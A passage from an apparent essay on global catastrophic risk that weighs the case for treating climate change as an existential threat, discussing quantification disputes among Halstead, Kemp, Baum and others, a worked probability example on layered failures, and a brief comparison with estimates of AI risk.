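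Those questions are a better reason for a broad center to hire a climate specialist than the size of the climate problem is. Thousands of scientists already study warming, but few of them also know about nuclear strategy or emergency food supplies.

### Risks that resist a number

Halstead quantified the indirect risks despite thin evidence. He argued that people who refuse to quantify them still have to judge which dangers matter most, and that a model at least lets people see where they disagree. He also warned that his figures could look more precise than they were.

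Kemp and colleagues think the uncertainty goes too deep for this, because researchers don't know the full range of outcomes, let alone their probabilities. They mention the minimax rule as an alternative, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcomes. The rule can help a government choose between climate policies, but a center can't use it to choose between working on climate change and working on AI. If extinction is a possible worst case for both, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is a thousand times more likely to cause it.

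They did offer one calculation in their reply to Burgess and colleagues. Disaster could come from emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, or the way people react. If each of these five layers has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 percent:

> 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

This assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough. Yet high emissions alone kill few people if the climate responds weakly or societies cope well. If a catastrophe required at least two of the five layers to fail, the chance would be only about 0.1 percent. Kemp and colleagues point out that the layers are not independent, but dependence does not necessarily raise the risk. If all five always failed together, the chance would be 1 percent, which is lower than their result but ten times the figure for at least two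 independent failures. The estimate therefore depends much more on how the layers interact than on how many there are.

Seth Baum takes a middle position. In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) argues that uncertainty about the effects of climate change is itself a reason to treat it as a global catastrophic risk. This is Ord's logic in reverse. On the bell curve centered on 2.7°C, the chance of more than 5°C of warming is about 0.2 percent. If the curve were 50 percent wider, the chance would be almost 3 percent. Scientists have narrowed the range of projected temperatures, but nobody has narrowed the range of ways societies might respond, and Baum thinks much of the danger lies in those responses, even with moderate warming.

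The risk of a climate-driven collapse is hard to quantify, but so is AI risk, so someone who takes Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI seriously can't dismiss such a collapse for that reason alone. But critics who call AI risk speculative have to accept that a chain from failed harvests to the end of civilization is speculative too.

A detailed account of how such a collapse could happen would do more to change the ranking than another estimate. Research on nuclear war went through this stage in the 1980s, when scientists first showed that smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests around the world, then tried to work out how many explosions it would take. Beard and colleagues presented this as the model for climate research, and conceded in 2021 that no clear and credible mechanism for a global climate catastrophe yet existed.
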